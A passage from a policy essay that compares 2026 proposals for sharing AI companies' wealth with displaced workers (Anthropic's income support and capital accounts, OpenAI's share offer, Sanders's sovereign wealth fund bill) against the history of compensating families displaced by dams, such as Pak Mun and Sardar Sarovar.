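In June, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published proposals for the United States that depend on the unemployment rate (Anthropic 2026). At about 5%, the government would offer measures such as training grants and wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and make monthly payments to people whose benefits had run out. If unemployment rose above any historical peak, the government would have to replace the income of much of the workforce for years.

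Wage insurance comes closest to what resettlement planners call livelihood restoration, because it makes up part of the gap between the old wage and the new one. Anthropic's version has a cap and a time limit, and the evidence on such schemes is encouraging in the United States but less so in Canada and Germany. In the worst case, Anthropic would let benefits converge on a common floor, because paying people in proportion to their old wages becomes harder to defend as fair or affordable when displacement lasts for years. A laid-off accountant and a laid-off cashier would eventually get the same amount. That may well be the right policy, but by the standard of the World Bank's resettlement rules it is subsistence relief.

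The trigger misses people who keep their jobs while their pay falls, as Anthropic recognises. A freelance illustrator whose fees have halved still counts as employed. Anthropic also asks governments to watch wages and labour's share of national income, but it doesn't say what level of either should start a payment.

It is also vague about who pays. For the worst case, Anthropic lists possible sources of money, including a higher capital gains tax, taxes on consumption and levies on AI use, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It describes itself as "ready and willing to pay our fair share", and says AI companies with transformative returns have an obligation to see those returns broadly shared. This is the closest any of the proposals comes to a voluntary pledge, but it has no percentage or date, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken it. Anthropic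 commits more firmly to being specific about the policies it proposes, paying for research into whether they work, and revising them.

In an essay the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a universal basic income, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He would turn to long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale. But nobody can tell a permanent fall from a long slump until years after the fall begins, so a government that waited for proof would pay late.

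### Shares held by the state

OpenAI published its own ideas on 6 April, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported. The best known is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, and could pay the returns directly to households. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the reasoning behind shared ownership is that as machines create more of the value, wealth goes to those who "own the robots", so more people need to own them. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's warning that the gains may concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

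OpenAI gave the fund no size and did not settle who would pay into it. Tech Policy Press called the mechanisms vague. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the ideas, describes them as "intentionally early and exploratory". The sums it mentions are for studying the ideas, through research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in free use of OpenAI's models. By June more than 400 people had responded, and OpenAI had stopped taking submissions.

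In private, OpenAI was discussing a more specific proposal. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI would donate shares to the government and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been talking to White House officials for over a year. Axios' *Trump* (2026) put the stakes under discussion in the industry at 1% to 5%. By July the figure was 5%, and the plan was for the other leading AI companies to give up a similar share. Tom's Hardware reported that none of them had indicated they would. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5% is about $43 billion. A 5% stake in Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, would have added about $48 billion.

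Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks at the beginning of July as very preliminary, and neither side has announced an agreement since. An offer under negotiation is weaker than a pledge because OpenAI can withdraw it without breaking a promise.

President Trump has spoken warmly of the idea, telling reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner in AI. Vice President Vance added that the president prefers shares to cash payments. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that Trump had voluntary stakes in mind. He named no percentage, and Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for carrying out the idea. The government already owns stakes in companies such as Intel and IBM, but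 it has no rule for passing the proceeds of an AI stake on to anybody. The purpose of such stakes could also change with the government. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reported that by October progressives were considering how to use them for their own goals, with the 2028 election in mind.

The only proposal drafted as legislation is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares. Sanders argues that AI learned from books, songs, code and conversations that belong to everybody, and that the public should share in the wealth a public resource generates.

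Under the U.S. Senate text, a company would pay the tax by issuing new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. It would spend no cash, but its existing owners' stake would fall from 100% to 50%. Whenever it later issued shares to staff or investors, it would owe more to the fund. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI services, AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robotics. Because the threshold is based on receipts, a company that was losing money would also owe the tax, though it would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause.

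Those terms are detailed enough for a court to enforce against a company, but the terms for paying people are much looser. The bill "authorizes" Congress to take out 5% of the fund's average market value each year, which only permits the spending. Congress would have to vote the money separately, and could put it towards direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment, "in such manner as Congress may provide". If the bill passed, companies would have a binding obligation to the fund, but a person who had lost her job would have no right to a payment from it.

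There may also be little cash to distribute. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, and his estimate of about $1,000 a person comes from paying out 5% of that, or $350 billion, each year. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends. To cover the full amount, the companies would have to pay dividends worth 5% of their market value every year. O'Brien reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not profitable.

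A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and place directors on company boards. Sanders values this control as much as the money, because he wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful developments. His fund therefore ranks well above OpenAI's on Trammell and Ho's scale. They note that a state fund that votes aggressively may give citizens more influence than millions of small shareholders would. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and unless both houses pass it first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

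### Shares held by individuals

Anthropic's main proposal for the present, while unemployment is still near 5%, is universal capital accounts. The federal government already opens investment accounts, known as Trump accounts, for newborns. Anthropic would make them permanent and extend them, first to young adults entering work and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Holders could draw on the money to retrain or relocate. The government could fund the accounts partly with shares in AI companies, though Anthropic doesn't offer a number of its own.

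The accounts would start early so that the money has longer to compound before people need it. Anthropic acknowledges that they would do little for anyone who loses a job soon, so they have to come with income support. In dam resettlement terms, the accounts are benefit-sharing, and they would not replace what any particular person had lost.

People with savings can already buy shares in an AI company. Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion (Anthropic 2026). *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell 2026) reported that the company had set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. These investors paid for their shares, so the sale compensates nobody. It may also make a compulsory transfer harder, because a tax like Sanders's would now dilute the holdings of everyone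 who bought shares.

### The terms side by side

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would receive | How much | Trigger | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | A distributor, for people in any country | 0% to 50% of each slice of profit | Profit above 0.1% of world output | Idea |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Already transferred | Causes the Foundation chooses | About 26% of OpenAI in October 2025 | None | Binding ownership, no duty to losers |
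| Anthropic's and Amodei's income support | Taxpayers, perhaps AI companies | Mostly people who lose work | Not fixed | High unemployment | Idea, with a general pledge to pay a "fair share" |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not settled | Every citizen | Not fixed | None | Idea |
| OpenAI's offer of shares | OpenAI, and others if they join | The US government, for the public | 1% to 5% of shares | An agreement | Preliminary talks, no deal announced |
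| Trump's public stakes | AI companies, voluntarily | "The American public" | Not fixed | An agreement | Public remarks |
| Sanders's bill | Companies with over $200 million in AI receipts | A federal fund, then whoever Congress chooses | 50% of shares, then up to 5% of the fund a year | Passage of the bill | Bill |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Government, perhaps with AI company shares | Americans, the young and most exposed first | Not fixed | None, to start at once | Idea |

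### What a company gets for its shares

Critics suspect that OpenAI wants something in return for a stake worth billions of dollars. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Altman may be trying to win over the public, befriend Trump or secure government contracts. Tom's Hardware linked the timing to regulation, noting that the 5% figure came out days after Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. The timing is weak evidence on its own, because Altman had already been pitching a government stake for months, and Fortune (2026) traced his efforts to well before Sanders went public.

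O'Keefe and colleagues openly list this motive among the reasons for a company to sign a Windfall Clause, because governments may be less likely to tax heavily or expropriate a firm that has promised to share. As a rough calculation, giving up 5% of a company for certain costs its owners as much, on average, as a one-in-ten chance of losing 50%. OpenAI's owners would therefore expect to gain from such a gift if they believed it would lower the risk of a tax like Sanders's by more than ten percentage points, over this Congress and later ones. The public would get $43 billion but lose part of its chance of getting ten times as much.

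OpenAI's self-interest in offering shares doesn't make them worth less to the people who receive them, but government ownership would give the state a reason not to use its power over the company. A government that held OpenAI shares would profit when OpenAI released a new model, and Axios pointed out that the same government may have to decide whether to limit the release. Families displaced by dams have faced the same conflict when the state that was supposed to make the electricity company pay them also owned it.

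Opponents of state ownership object on other grounds. The American Action Forum argues that a government with shares in an industry's dominant firms threatens competition. David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief adviser on AI, has warned against such stakes, partly because of what Democrats might do with them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) attacks Sanders's bill as a new regulatory regime for the technology industry. Tech Policy Press instead criticises OpenAI for combining its ideas with requests for subsidies and faster construction of energy infrastructure, while the communities that host data centres bear the most direct costs.

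The government may not keep even the shares it already holds. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a shareholder was suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department to undo the federal stake in the company.

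## Deciding who counts as a loser and how much they are owed

OpenAI's fund would pay every citizen and Sanders's would pay whomever Congress chose, so neither has to define who has lost from AI. A promise to compensate the losers requires deciding who they are and how much each has lost. Dam authorities have made both decisions for decades, and most of their recorded mistakes were leaving people out or paying them too little.

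### The census, the cut-off date and the title deed

Under the World Bank's *ESS5* (2018), the rules that applied to the couple in the valley, the borrower sorts everyone in the census into three classes:

- People with formal rights to the land, such as a registered title or a lease.
- People without papers whose claim national law recognises or could recognise, for instance because their family has farmed there by custom for generations.
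- People with no recognisable claim, who may be squatters, seasonal herders or fishers.

Only people in the first two classes receive payment for land. The borrower must also deal with the claims of people who are away during the census for a good reason, such as herders who use the valley for part of the year. Where the law allows, deeds and compensation accounts should carry the names of both spouses, so that a wife does not depend on her husband for her share.

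The list closes on the cut-off date. The borrower has to publicise this date throughout the area in local languages and warn newcomers that they may have to leave. A house built or an orchard planted after the date earns no payment, unless the family needed it to support itself while it waited. This rule stops people from moving in to claim money, but it also fixes the list while the population keeps changing. The men in Gujarat who turned 18 too late, for example, got no land. Lenders therefore treat the date as temporary. Development Asia (2026), the Asian Development Bank's knowledge site, describes it as having "limited validity". EBRD's *ESR 5* (2025), guidance from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, keeps the same combination of census, cut-off date and three classes.

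A lender's rules apply only where it lends, and national law has often been narrower. *Dams, Displacement, Policy and Law in India*, a paper by Hemadri, Mander and Nagaraj for the World Commission on Dams, reports that under India's Land Acquisition Act of 1894, authorities in practice paid only people with undisputed legal title. Tenants, sharecroppers, farm labourers and artisans usually got nothing, though they were among the poorest, and nobody got anything for shared grazing land or forest. Even owners could fail to prove title, because village accountants kept inaccurate and sometimes corrupt records. India replaced the act in 2013 with a law that also covers tenants and labourers, but most of its large dams had displaced people decades earlier.

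### People missing from the count

A family that the census misses may get nothing, so being left out can cost it more than being underpaid. Some undercounts have been very large.

| Project | Planners' figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bargi dam, India | 70,000 people in 101 villages | 114,000 people in 162 villages |
| Pak Mun dam, Thailand | 241 households | 1,700 households |
| West African Gas Pipeline, Nigeria | 3.48 people per household | 5.4, the national average |

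Hemadri and colleagues report that the authority at Bargi filled the reservoir without warning, and that 44,000 more people lost their homes or land than officials had notified. The project's whole budget for re-establishing displaced people was 1.7 million rupees, about 15 rupees per person. For Pak Mun, Probe International (2000) gives the figures in the table, while *Water Knowledge #1*, a research review, reports 262 planned households and 912 actual ones. In both sources, the actual number was more than three times the planned number.

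The World Bank's Inspection Panel found that the pipeline's planners had ignored the local system of land tenure, in which an extended family shares rights to a plot. Taking a plot therefore displaced relatives whom nobody had listed. If the affected households were of average size, the planners missed more than a third of the people in them. Poor identification of risks, including who lived in the affected area, was the most common problem in the Panel's resettlement cases, appearing in 20 of 22. These cases began as complaints, so they can't show how often ordinary projects miscount the people they affect.

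The Bank couldn't have answered that question from its own files. River Resource Hub's *Dammed, Displaced and Forgotten* reports that in 2009 the Bank had displacement figures for only 204 of 747 active projects that involved resettlement. The Bank's evaluators publicly criticised managers for not keeping even basic statistics, according to Brookings' *Is the World Bank Retreating from Protecting People Displaced by its Policies*. An independent review quoted in *An Overview of Revisions to the World Bank Resettlement Policy* concluded that when the Bank signed the Sardar Sarovar loans in 1985, nobody knew how many people the project would displace. National totals are also uncertain. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC, 2017) gives an official figure of at least 15 million people displaced by dams in China and another estimate of 22.8 million.

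Those who pay compensation have a reason to undercount the people harmed, because each household they leave out makes the project look cheaper. Even when planners count honestly, the rules exclude some people. If a dam changes a river's flow and a farmer downstream harvests less, the World Bank doesn't treat that farmer as displaced, since the project has neither taken the land nor restricted its use. The borrower must consider the loss under a general standard on environmental and social risks, but the resettlement rules on census and replacement cost don't apply. *Water Knowledge #1* estimates that dams harm millions of people who live downstream and depend on natural floods.

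### Four ways to set the amount

Once the authority has its list, it has to choose a standard of payment, which can change the bill several times over.

Market value is what a buyer would have paid for the asset. It is the easiest standard to check, and recorded sales leave officials less room to favour their friends. It works badly where land rarely changes hands or where the recorded prices are false. Indian authorities averaged the registered prices of similar land over the previous three or five years, but buyers and sellers routinely declared low prices to save on registration fees. A law that restricted sales of tribal land to outsiders protected tribal owners from losing it, but also lowered its price. A 30% supplement for compulsory purchase did not close the gap. A committee that investigated the Srisailam dam in southern India, quoted by Hemadri and colleagues, compared what people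 received in rupees with what a replacement would have cost:

| Asset | Paid | Cost to replace | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acre of dry land | 932 | about 5,000 | 19% |
| Acre of irrigated ("wet") land | 2,332 | 13,800 | 17% |
| Stone house | 5,561 | 11,564 | 48% |
| Hut | 645 | 2,500 | 26% |

Villagers supplied the replacement costs for the houses and may have overstated them. But the average family's landholding shrank by 53% to 63% after the move, as one would expect if the money bought much less land than people had lost.

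Replacement cost is based on what the family must buy to replace what it lost. For farmland, the World Bank counts the price of equally productive land nearby plus the cost of preparing it. A new house must meet a minimum standard even if the old one did not. However, the payer usually chooses who makes the estimate. On the West African pipeline, the valuers started from prices well below the market and left out inflation and the future income from perennial crops. A calculation error then reduced payments to a tenth of what even this method would have given.

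An authority can also give land for land. The authority then bears the risk that land prices will rise, and farmers can go on using their skills. In Gujarat, the state bought land for Sardar Sarovar families on the open market, at prices much higher than the compensation rates. But equivalent land is hard to find. The authority behind a power project in Kenya moved four Maasai villages and gave them land. The Inspection Panel approved of the principle but found the new pasture very poor and cut by steep ravines, so that most families could not keep their milk cows near home. Some villagers had earned their living as guides or by selling crafts to tourists, and grazing land could not replace that income.

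Livelihood restoration, the most expensive standard, covers wages, fishing and firewood as well as property. The couple in the valley needed $12,000 to replace their land and house, and their income still fell by $900 a year. Replacing that income would take an $18,000 investment earning 5%, so the payer would owe $30,000 in all. But if the payer tops up whatever the couple earn, they gain little from earning more. And if their income falls after a drought, they and the payer will probably disagree about the cause.

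### Cernea's eight risks and the economists' reply

Cernea explains why paying for assets so often leaves people poor with a model of eight impoverishment risks:

1. Landlessness: the family loses the land its income depends on.
2. Joblessness: labourers, tenants and shopkeepers lose their work, including people who owned nothing.
3. Homelessness: temporary shelter becomes permanent, or the new house costs more than the payment.
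4. Marginalisation: families slide down the economic ladder, for example from farming their own land to working for others.
5. Food insecurity: harvests stop before new fields produce.
6. Illness and death: crowding, bad water and stress make people sick.
7. Loss of common property: pasture, forest and fishing grounds are gone.
8. Social disarticulation: the networks of relatives and neighbours who lend money and share work break up.

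A payment for land and a house directly addresses landlessness and homelessness. It helps with the other risks only if a substitute is for sale and the payment is enough to buy it. The losses also reinforce one another, because a family without fields needs to borrow food from neighbours who have lost their fields too. Cernea therefore objects to "merely compensating" people. In the volume he edited, Lakshman Mahapatra reviews the Indian research on each risk and shows how it turned into poverty. Cernea's model works well as a checklist, but it does not weight the risks, so a planner can't use it to calculate how much a family should receive.

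Economists can reply that Cernea has shown only that payments are too small. By their definition, full compensation is the sum that would leave a person as well off as before, in that person's own judgement. If a family would accept $40,000 to give up its fields, fishing and neighbours, a payment of $12,000 fails because it is $28,000 short. On this view, the eight risks are losses that the valuer left out. Cash also has an advantage over any package officials design, because people can spend it on what they want. Some would rather open a shop in town than farm a plateau, and the World Bank's rules allow cash for people who want to leave the land.

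The reply is correct by definition, but it depends on somebody measuring the sum honestly and on markets where the family can spend it. Payers don't ask people what they would accept, and people would have reason to exaggerate if they expected to be paid whatever they named. One family also can't buy back a forest or a village. In its own guidance, the World Bank says that cash is "seldom an effective way" to compensate for lost natural resources.

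The field evidence often fits both sides. Hemadri and colleagues cite many studies in which rural families spent their compensation within months on old debts, drink and motorcycles, or lost it to fraud. They also describe Nanhe Ram, a farmer whose village disappeared under the Hasdeo Bango reservoir. His first payment, in 1977, was 540 rupees. A revenue officer was waiting at his home and took 300 of it for land tax, and he spent the rest on daily needs. Fifteen years later he received another 2,000 rupees, which he used to repay a moneylender. Cernea could say that no sum paid this way would have made him a farmer again, while an economist could point out that nobody had tried paying a substantial sum.

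### Pak Mun, where a river was paid for in cash

The Pak Mun dam in north-eastern Thailand is a useful test because the main loss it caused was in fishing, which cannot be measured by area. The Electricity Generating Authority of Thailand (EGAT) completed the 136-megawatt dam in 1994 with the World Bank's help, near where the Mun River meets the Mekong. The Bank defended the project by noting that the reservoir would cover 60 square kilometres at its peak, nearly all of which already flooded every year. The project therefore flooded little new land, but that measure did not count the families who lived partly from the river's fish.

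Fish catches fell at Thailand's Pak Mun Dam, and the state utility EGAT had to pay nearly $16 million in unplanned compensation for lost fisheries, according to Oneindia (2006). Probe International reported that by March 2000, 6,202 households had received money for the three years of construction but none for the permanent loss. The encyclopaedia article *Pak Mun Dam* puts the fisheries payments by 2000 at 357 million baht, almost as much as the 378 million EGAT paid for relocation, with claims for another 200 million unsettled.

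Probe International also reports that the value of the annual catch on the lower river fell by about $1.4 million, and that fishers had to close 70 large traps that had brought in another $212,000 a year. Replacing that income permanently would take an investment of about $32 million earning 5% a year, roughly twice what EGAT paid. By this rough calculation, the economists are right that the cash was too little.

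Other evidence supports Cernea. In December 1999, AFP's *World Bank urged to compensate Thai villagers over Pak Mun dam* reported that more than 3,000 villagers had been camping at the dam since March, demanding 2.4 hectares of land for each family to replace their income from fishing. Some families could not adjust to life away from the river, so they left the houses they had received as compensation to look for jobs or better land. *Water Knowledge #1* cites a 2016 study that still found low rice harvests and reduced fishing incomes about 25 years after the dam was built. Many children had left school to work in Bangkok.

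The World Bank evaluators gave a more favourable account of what people did with EGAT's higher payments for land. The two accounts are compatible, because people who owned land had something to sell, while people who lived from the river did not. Cash seems to have worked best for people whose losses were easiest to price.

### Drawing a line around losses from AI

Surveyors can mark the height a reservoir will reach, but nobody can draw a similar line between people who lost income to AI and people who lost it for other reasons. A translator might lose one client to bankruptcy, another to a cheaper rival who uses AI, and a third to a company that now translates its own documents with a chatbot. Officials running a programme that pays only for losses from AI would have to decide how much of her lost income to count.

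The people who know most about the cause of a layoff may have reasons to misreport it. If AI companies or employers had to pay compensation, an employer would tend to attribute the layoff to weak sales. If the government paid, the employer and the worker would both benefit from blaming AI.

The United States has run such a programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave income support and retraining to workers who could prove that they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under President Clinton, writes that inquiries into the cause often delayed help when workers needed it most, and that the programme reached only a very small share of displaced workers. It was also unfair, because workers who lost their jobs to trade could get substantial help while those who lost theirs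 to automation or a bankruptcy could not, though all of them had the same problem.

Groups that fall out of resettlement counts have close counterparts in an economy disrupted by AI:

| In the valley | In the labour market |
|---|---|
| Tenants and labourers without title | Freelancers and informal workers without an employment record |
| Children who reach adulthood after the cut-off date | Graduates trained for jobs that employers no longer fill |
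| Farmers downstream | Shops and suppliers that relied on laid-off workers' spending |
| Families who keep the house but lose the fishing | Workers who keep their jobs at lower pay |

Sperling calls the young people in this position "the pre-displaced". He cites Stanford research, which some dispute, that found employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. Because the pre-displaced cannot point to a job they lost, a cut-off date based on past employment would exclude them, just as Gujarat's cut-off date excluded boys of 17.

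The four standards of payment also apply differently when the loss is a job. A job has no market value, because its holder cannot sell it. Replacement cost would be the price of retraining for an equally good job, assuming one exists. The equivalent of land for land is a job for a job, which is close to Sperling's proposal to use the wealth from AI to fund millions of jobs in care, teaching and counselling. He proposes this partly because long-term unemployment damages health and self-respect in ways that money does not repair, which is Cernea's argument applied to wages. AI may learn to do the new jobs too. Sperling expects people to keep wanting human carers and teachers, which is plausible for some of this work but unproven for 20 million jobs, the number he uses as an example. Wage insurance, the closest equivalent to livelihood restoration, requires a record of the worker's earlier earnings.

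### What the stakes would pay each person

Columbia Gorge News puts Sanders's yearly payment at $1,045 a person, which implies a population of about 335 million. The table below applies the same 5% payout and population to the smaller stakes under discussion. The results are illustrative because OpenAI has not proposed a payout rate and its shares may pay no dividends for years.

| Stake | Value of stake | Paid out each year | Per US resident |
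|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the large AI companies, as Sanders values them | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,045 |
| 5% of OpenAI and 5% of Anthropic, at the valuations reported in the first half of 2026 | $91 billion | $4.5 billion | $14 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 1% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $8.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $1 |

*OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI had reduced both its funding target and the valuation it was asking for, because few investors were interested. The comparison hardly depends on the exact valuation, because each $100 billion change in it changes the payment from a 5% stake by about 75 cents a person.

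Sperling's examples of American pay run from $50,000 for an ordinary worker to more than $130,000 for a typical software developer. If each lost their job and found another at three quarters of the old pay, the ordinary worker would lose $12,500 a year and the developer $32,500. Sanders's fund would pay each of them $1,045, which is 8% of the ordinary worker's loss and 3% of the developer's. A 5% stake in OpenAI would replace about a two-thousandth of the ordinary worker's loss. Even with a smaller pay cut, $1,045 would fully compensate someone on $50,000 only if the new job paid at most 2% less than the old one.

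### Paying everyone or paying the losers

Universal payments avoid nearly every problem described so far. They need no census of losers, proof of cause or valuation, and the graduate without a first job gets the same as the laid-off accountant. Advocates also argue that a programme that pays everybody is harder to abolish. But a universal payment large enough to matter is expensive. Sperling puts Sam Altman's earlier plan for an American Equity Fund at about $3.6 trillion a year, or roughly $10,700 per resident. That is ten times the payout Sanders expects from owning half the industry, but still less than the ordinary worker's $12,500.

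The same money gives each person much more if it is split among fewer people. If AI cost 10 million Americans their jobs and a government could identify all of them, $350 billion would pay each one $35,000 a year. Now suppose the test of whether AI caused a job loss wrongly rejects 4 million of these losers and admits 4 million people who lost their jobs for other reasons. The 6 million losers who pass still get $35,000 each, so the average loser gets $21,000, about twenty times the universal payment. But the 4 million rejected losers get nothing, as the unlisted villagers at Bargi got nothing from their project's plan. Whether that is better than $1,045 for everybody depends on how much weight one gives to the people the test wrongly rejects, and on whether they have anything else to live on.

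A small stake would pay too little even if the money went only to the people who lose. A 5% holding in OpenAI would pay those 10 million people about $210 a year each, assuming no errors and no administrative costs.

Sperling proposes to target help at people who have lost work or lack security, whatever the cause. One of his illustrations includes wage insurance or training for 50 million people a year. Dividing $350 billion among that many people would give each $7,000, more than half of the ordinary worker's loss. He expects that extending benefits to the middle class would win much of the political support that universal payments have.

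If the authority doesn't have to establish what caused a loss, it needs to know what people earned before and what they earn now. Tax and payroll records already show this for most employees in rich countries. Few dam authorities had such a good baseline. The records are weaker for freelancers and informal workers, and they contain nothing useful about people who have never had a job. A payer that relied on these records would need a separate rule for new graduates, such as counting them by the occupation they trained for, and would have to update it regularly, as World Bank borrowers must update an old census.

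## Paying before the harm: money set aside and steps held back

A payer that knows whom it owes, and how much, can still delay payment. In a dam project, delay is risky for the people owed money because they lose their leverage once the reservoir fills. Until then, they can block the access road, go to court or persuade a lender to withhold funds. The Cree of northern Quebec negotiated the James Bay agreement while the dams were still under construction.

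An authority's financial reason to pay can shrink sharply once the reservoir starts to fill. Suppose an authority has borrowed $200 million at 8% interest to build a dam and still owes the people of the valley $30 million. Each year of delay costs it $16 million in interest, plus lost electricity sales. If the families can hold up the filling for two years, the delay would cost at least $32 million, so paying them is cheaper than fighting them. Once the gates close, paying the same $30 million gains the authority only a better reputation and perhaps fewer lawsuits.

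There are two ways to protect a promise against this. The payer can hand over money before the harm, or somebody can block a step the payer wants to take until it has paid.

### What an advance is worth

Let *s* be the share of a promise that the payer hands over in advance, and *q* the probability that it pays the rest afterwards. Then

expected delivery = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

The couple in the valley had lost land and a house that would cost $12,000 to replace. If the authority pays half before the flood and has a 20% chance of paying the other half later, they can expect $6,000 plus a fifth of $6,000 on average, or $7,200, which is 60% of the promised amount. The table gives the result for other illustrative values.

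| Chance that the payer pays the rest later (*q*) | Nothing in advance | 20% in advance | 50% in advance | 80% in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 60% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 90% | 96% |

Advances matter most when the payer is unreliable. Moving another tenth of the money forward adds eight percentage points to expected delivery if *q* is 20%, but only two points if *q* is 80%. However, a payer that doesn't intend to pay later is also the most likely to refuse an advance. Holding back a step is meant to raise *q* instead. Raising *q* from 20% to 80% does as much for the couple as an advance of three quarters of the money.

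The formula measures how much of the promised money arrives, and the promise may be much less than the loss. It also treats late money as if it were worth as much as early money. At the Hasdeo Bango reservoir in India, the farmer Nanhe Ram received his second payment of 2,000 rupees 15 years after the first. If prices rose by 8% a year, it bought what 630 rupees would have bought when he moved.

Help with livelihoods came equally late there. Hemadri and colleagues report that the government started its first few programmes for the displaced families around the time of that second payment, after pressure from activists. It spent about 20 million rupees in the area with little success. A poultry farm closed after a few months because the birds died, and the spinning looms rarely had raw material. By the late 1990s only 60 of the 208 families who had moved to Nanhe Ram's resettlement village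 were still there, so the late help could no longer reach many of the people it was meant for.

### What happened when the money was short

Scudder's survey of 50 dams also recorded whether there was enough money for resettlement.

| Funds for resettlement | Dams | Adverse outcome | Positive outcome | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 25 | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Adequate throughout | 7 | 3 | 4 | 57% |

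If funding made no difference, a split this uneven would come up by chance about once in 225 times. The link is therefore probably real, but the table isn't enough to tell how much of it is cause and effect. Governments that set aside enough money may also have planned better and cared more about the result. Scudder judged both the funding and the outcome himself, so knowing that a resettlement had failed could have led him to rate its funding as inadequate. Three of the seven well-funded dams still failed, so enough money did not guarantee success.

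In its 1994 review of resettlement, the World Bank likewise counted timely funding among the conditions for success. In the 2014 review, the Bank's reviewers blamed most late payments on a lack of money and found that numerous projects had no budget for acquiring land. Some borrowers that had run out of money relied on people to donate land for roads and other works, which shifted the cost of the shortage to those people. The reviewers recommended that the Bank offer to finance land and resettlement itself whenever the borrower's funding was uncertain, and that it simplify its procedures for doing so.

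These findings suggest that many payers fail to pay on time because they spent the money on construction or never set it aside, not because they decided to break a promise. An authority can prevent this by putting the resettlement money in a separate account before it pays the contractor. A legal right to sue is less useful to families in such cases, because the authority has no money to pay them.

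### The dam that could rise only as people resettled

Sardar Sarovar, the dam in Gujarat whose resettled families did relatively well in the 2017 survey, had one of the strictest rules on paper about resettling people before flooding their land. The dam also floods land in Madhya Pradesh and Maharashtra, and the three states and Rajasthan spent years disputing the river's water. A tribunal settled the dispute in December 1979 with a final order, called an award. Its terms appear in the Supreme Court of India's *Narmada Bachao Andolan v. Union of India* (2000) and in a petition that the displaced people's movement filed a month after that judgment.

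Gujarat had to pay for resettlement in all three states. It had to provide irrigable land and house sites a year before each stage of flooding for families willing to move to Gujarat. For families who weren't, their home state had to make similar arrangements. The tribunal also ruled that "in no event" could the reservoir cover land in the other two states until the families there had their compensation, arrangements for their resettlement were in place, and officials had told them so. In a separate case, the Supreme Court required the states to complete resettlement six months before the water came.

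A rule like this suits a dam because the height of the wall determines which villages flood. The authority can resettle everyone below a certain level, raise the wall to that level, and then start on the next villages. Families higher up keep their leverage in the meantime, because the authority still wants a taller dam. In 2000 the wall stood at 88 metres, about 50 metres short of its planned height.

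The government could have finished the planning before it approved the project. S. P. Bharucha, the dissenting judge in the 2000 case, quoted a 1986 note from the Ministry of Water Resources. The ministry could wait about three years for environmental surveys and detailed plans, including resettlement plans, or it could approve the dam at once with conditions. Its officials thought the arguments against waiting were "very strong", because costs would rise and work already done would be wasted. The government approved the dam in 1987. One condition, which the Supreme Court of India quoted in a later case, was that the resettlement plans "be so drawn as to be completed ahead of reservoir filling".

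The Narmada Bachao Andolan, or Save the Narmada Movement, went to the Supreme Court in 1994, and the court halted construction. In February 1999 it let the wall rise from about 80 metres to 88. On 18 October 2000, by two votes to one, it allowed construction to continue under these rules:

- The wall could go to 90 metres immediately.
- Above 90 metres, it could rise only in step with resettlement, and only after a committee called the Relief and Rehabilitation Sub-group had approved each stage.
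- The committee had to consult three complaints authorities, one for each state, headed by retired judges.
- Each stage also needed environmental clearance and the permission of the Narmada Control Authority, the body that oversees the tribunal's award.
- If the states could not settle a dispute, the prime minister would decide it.

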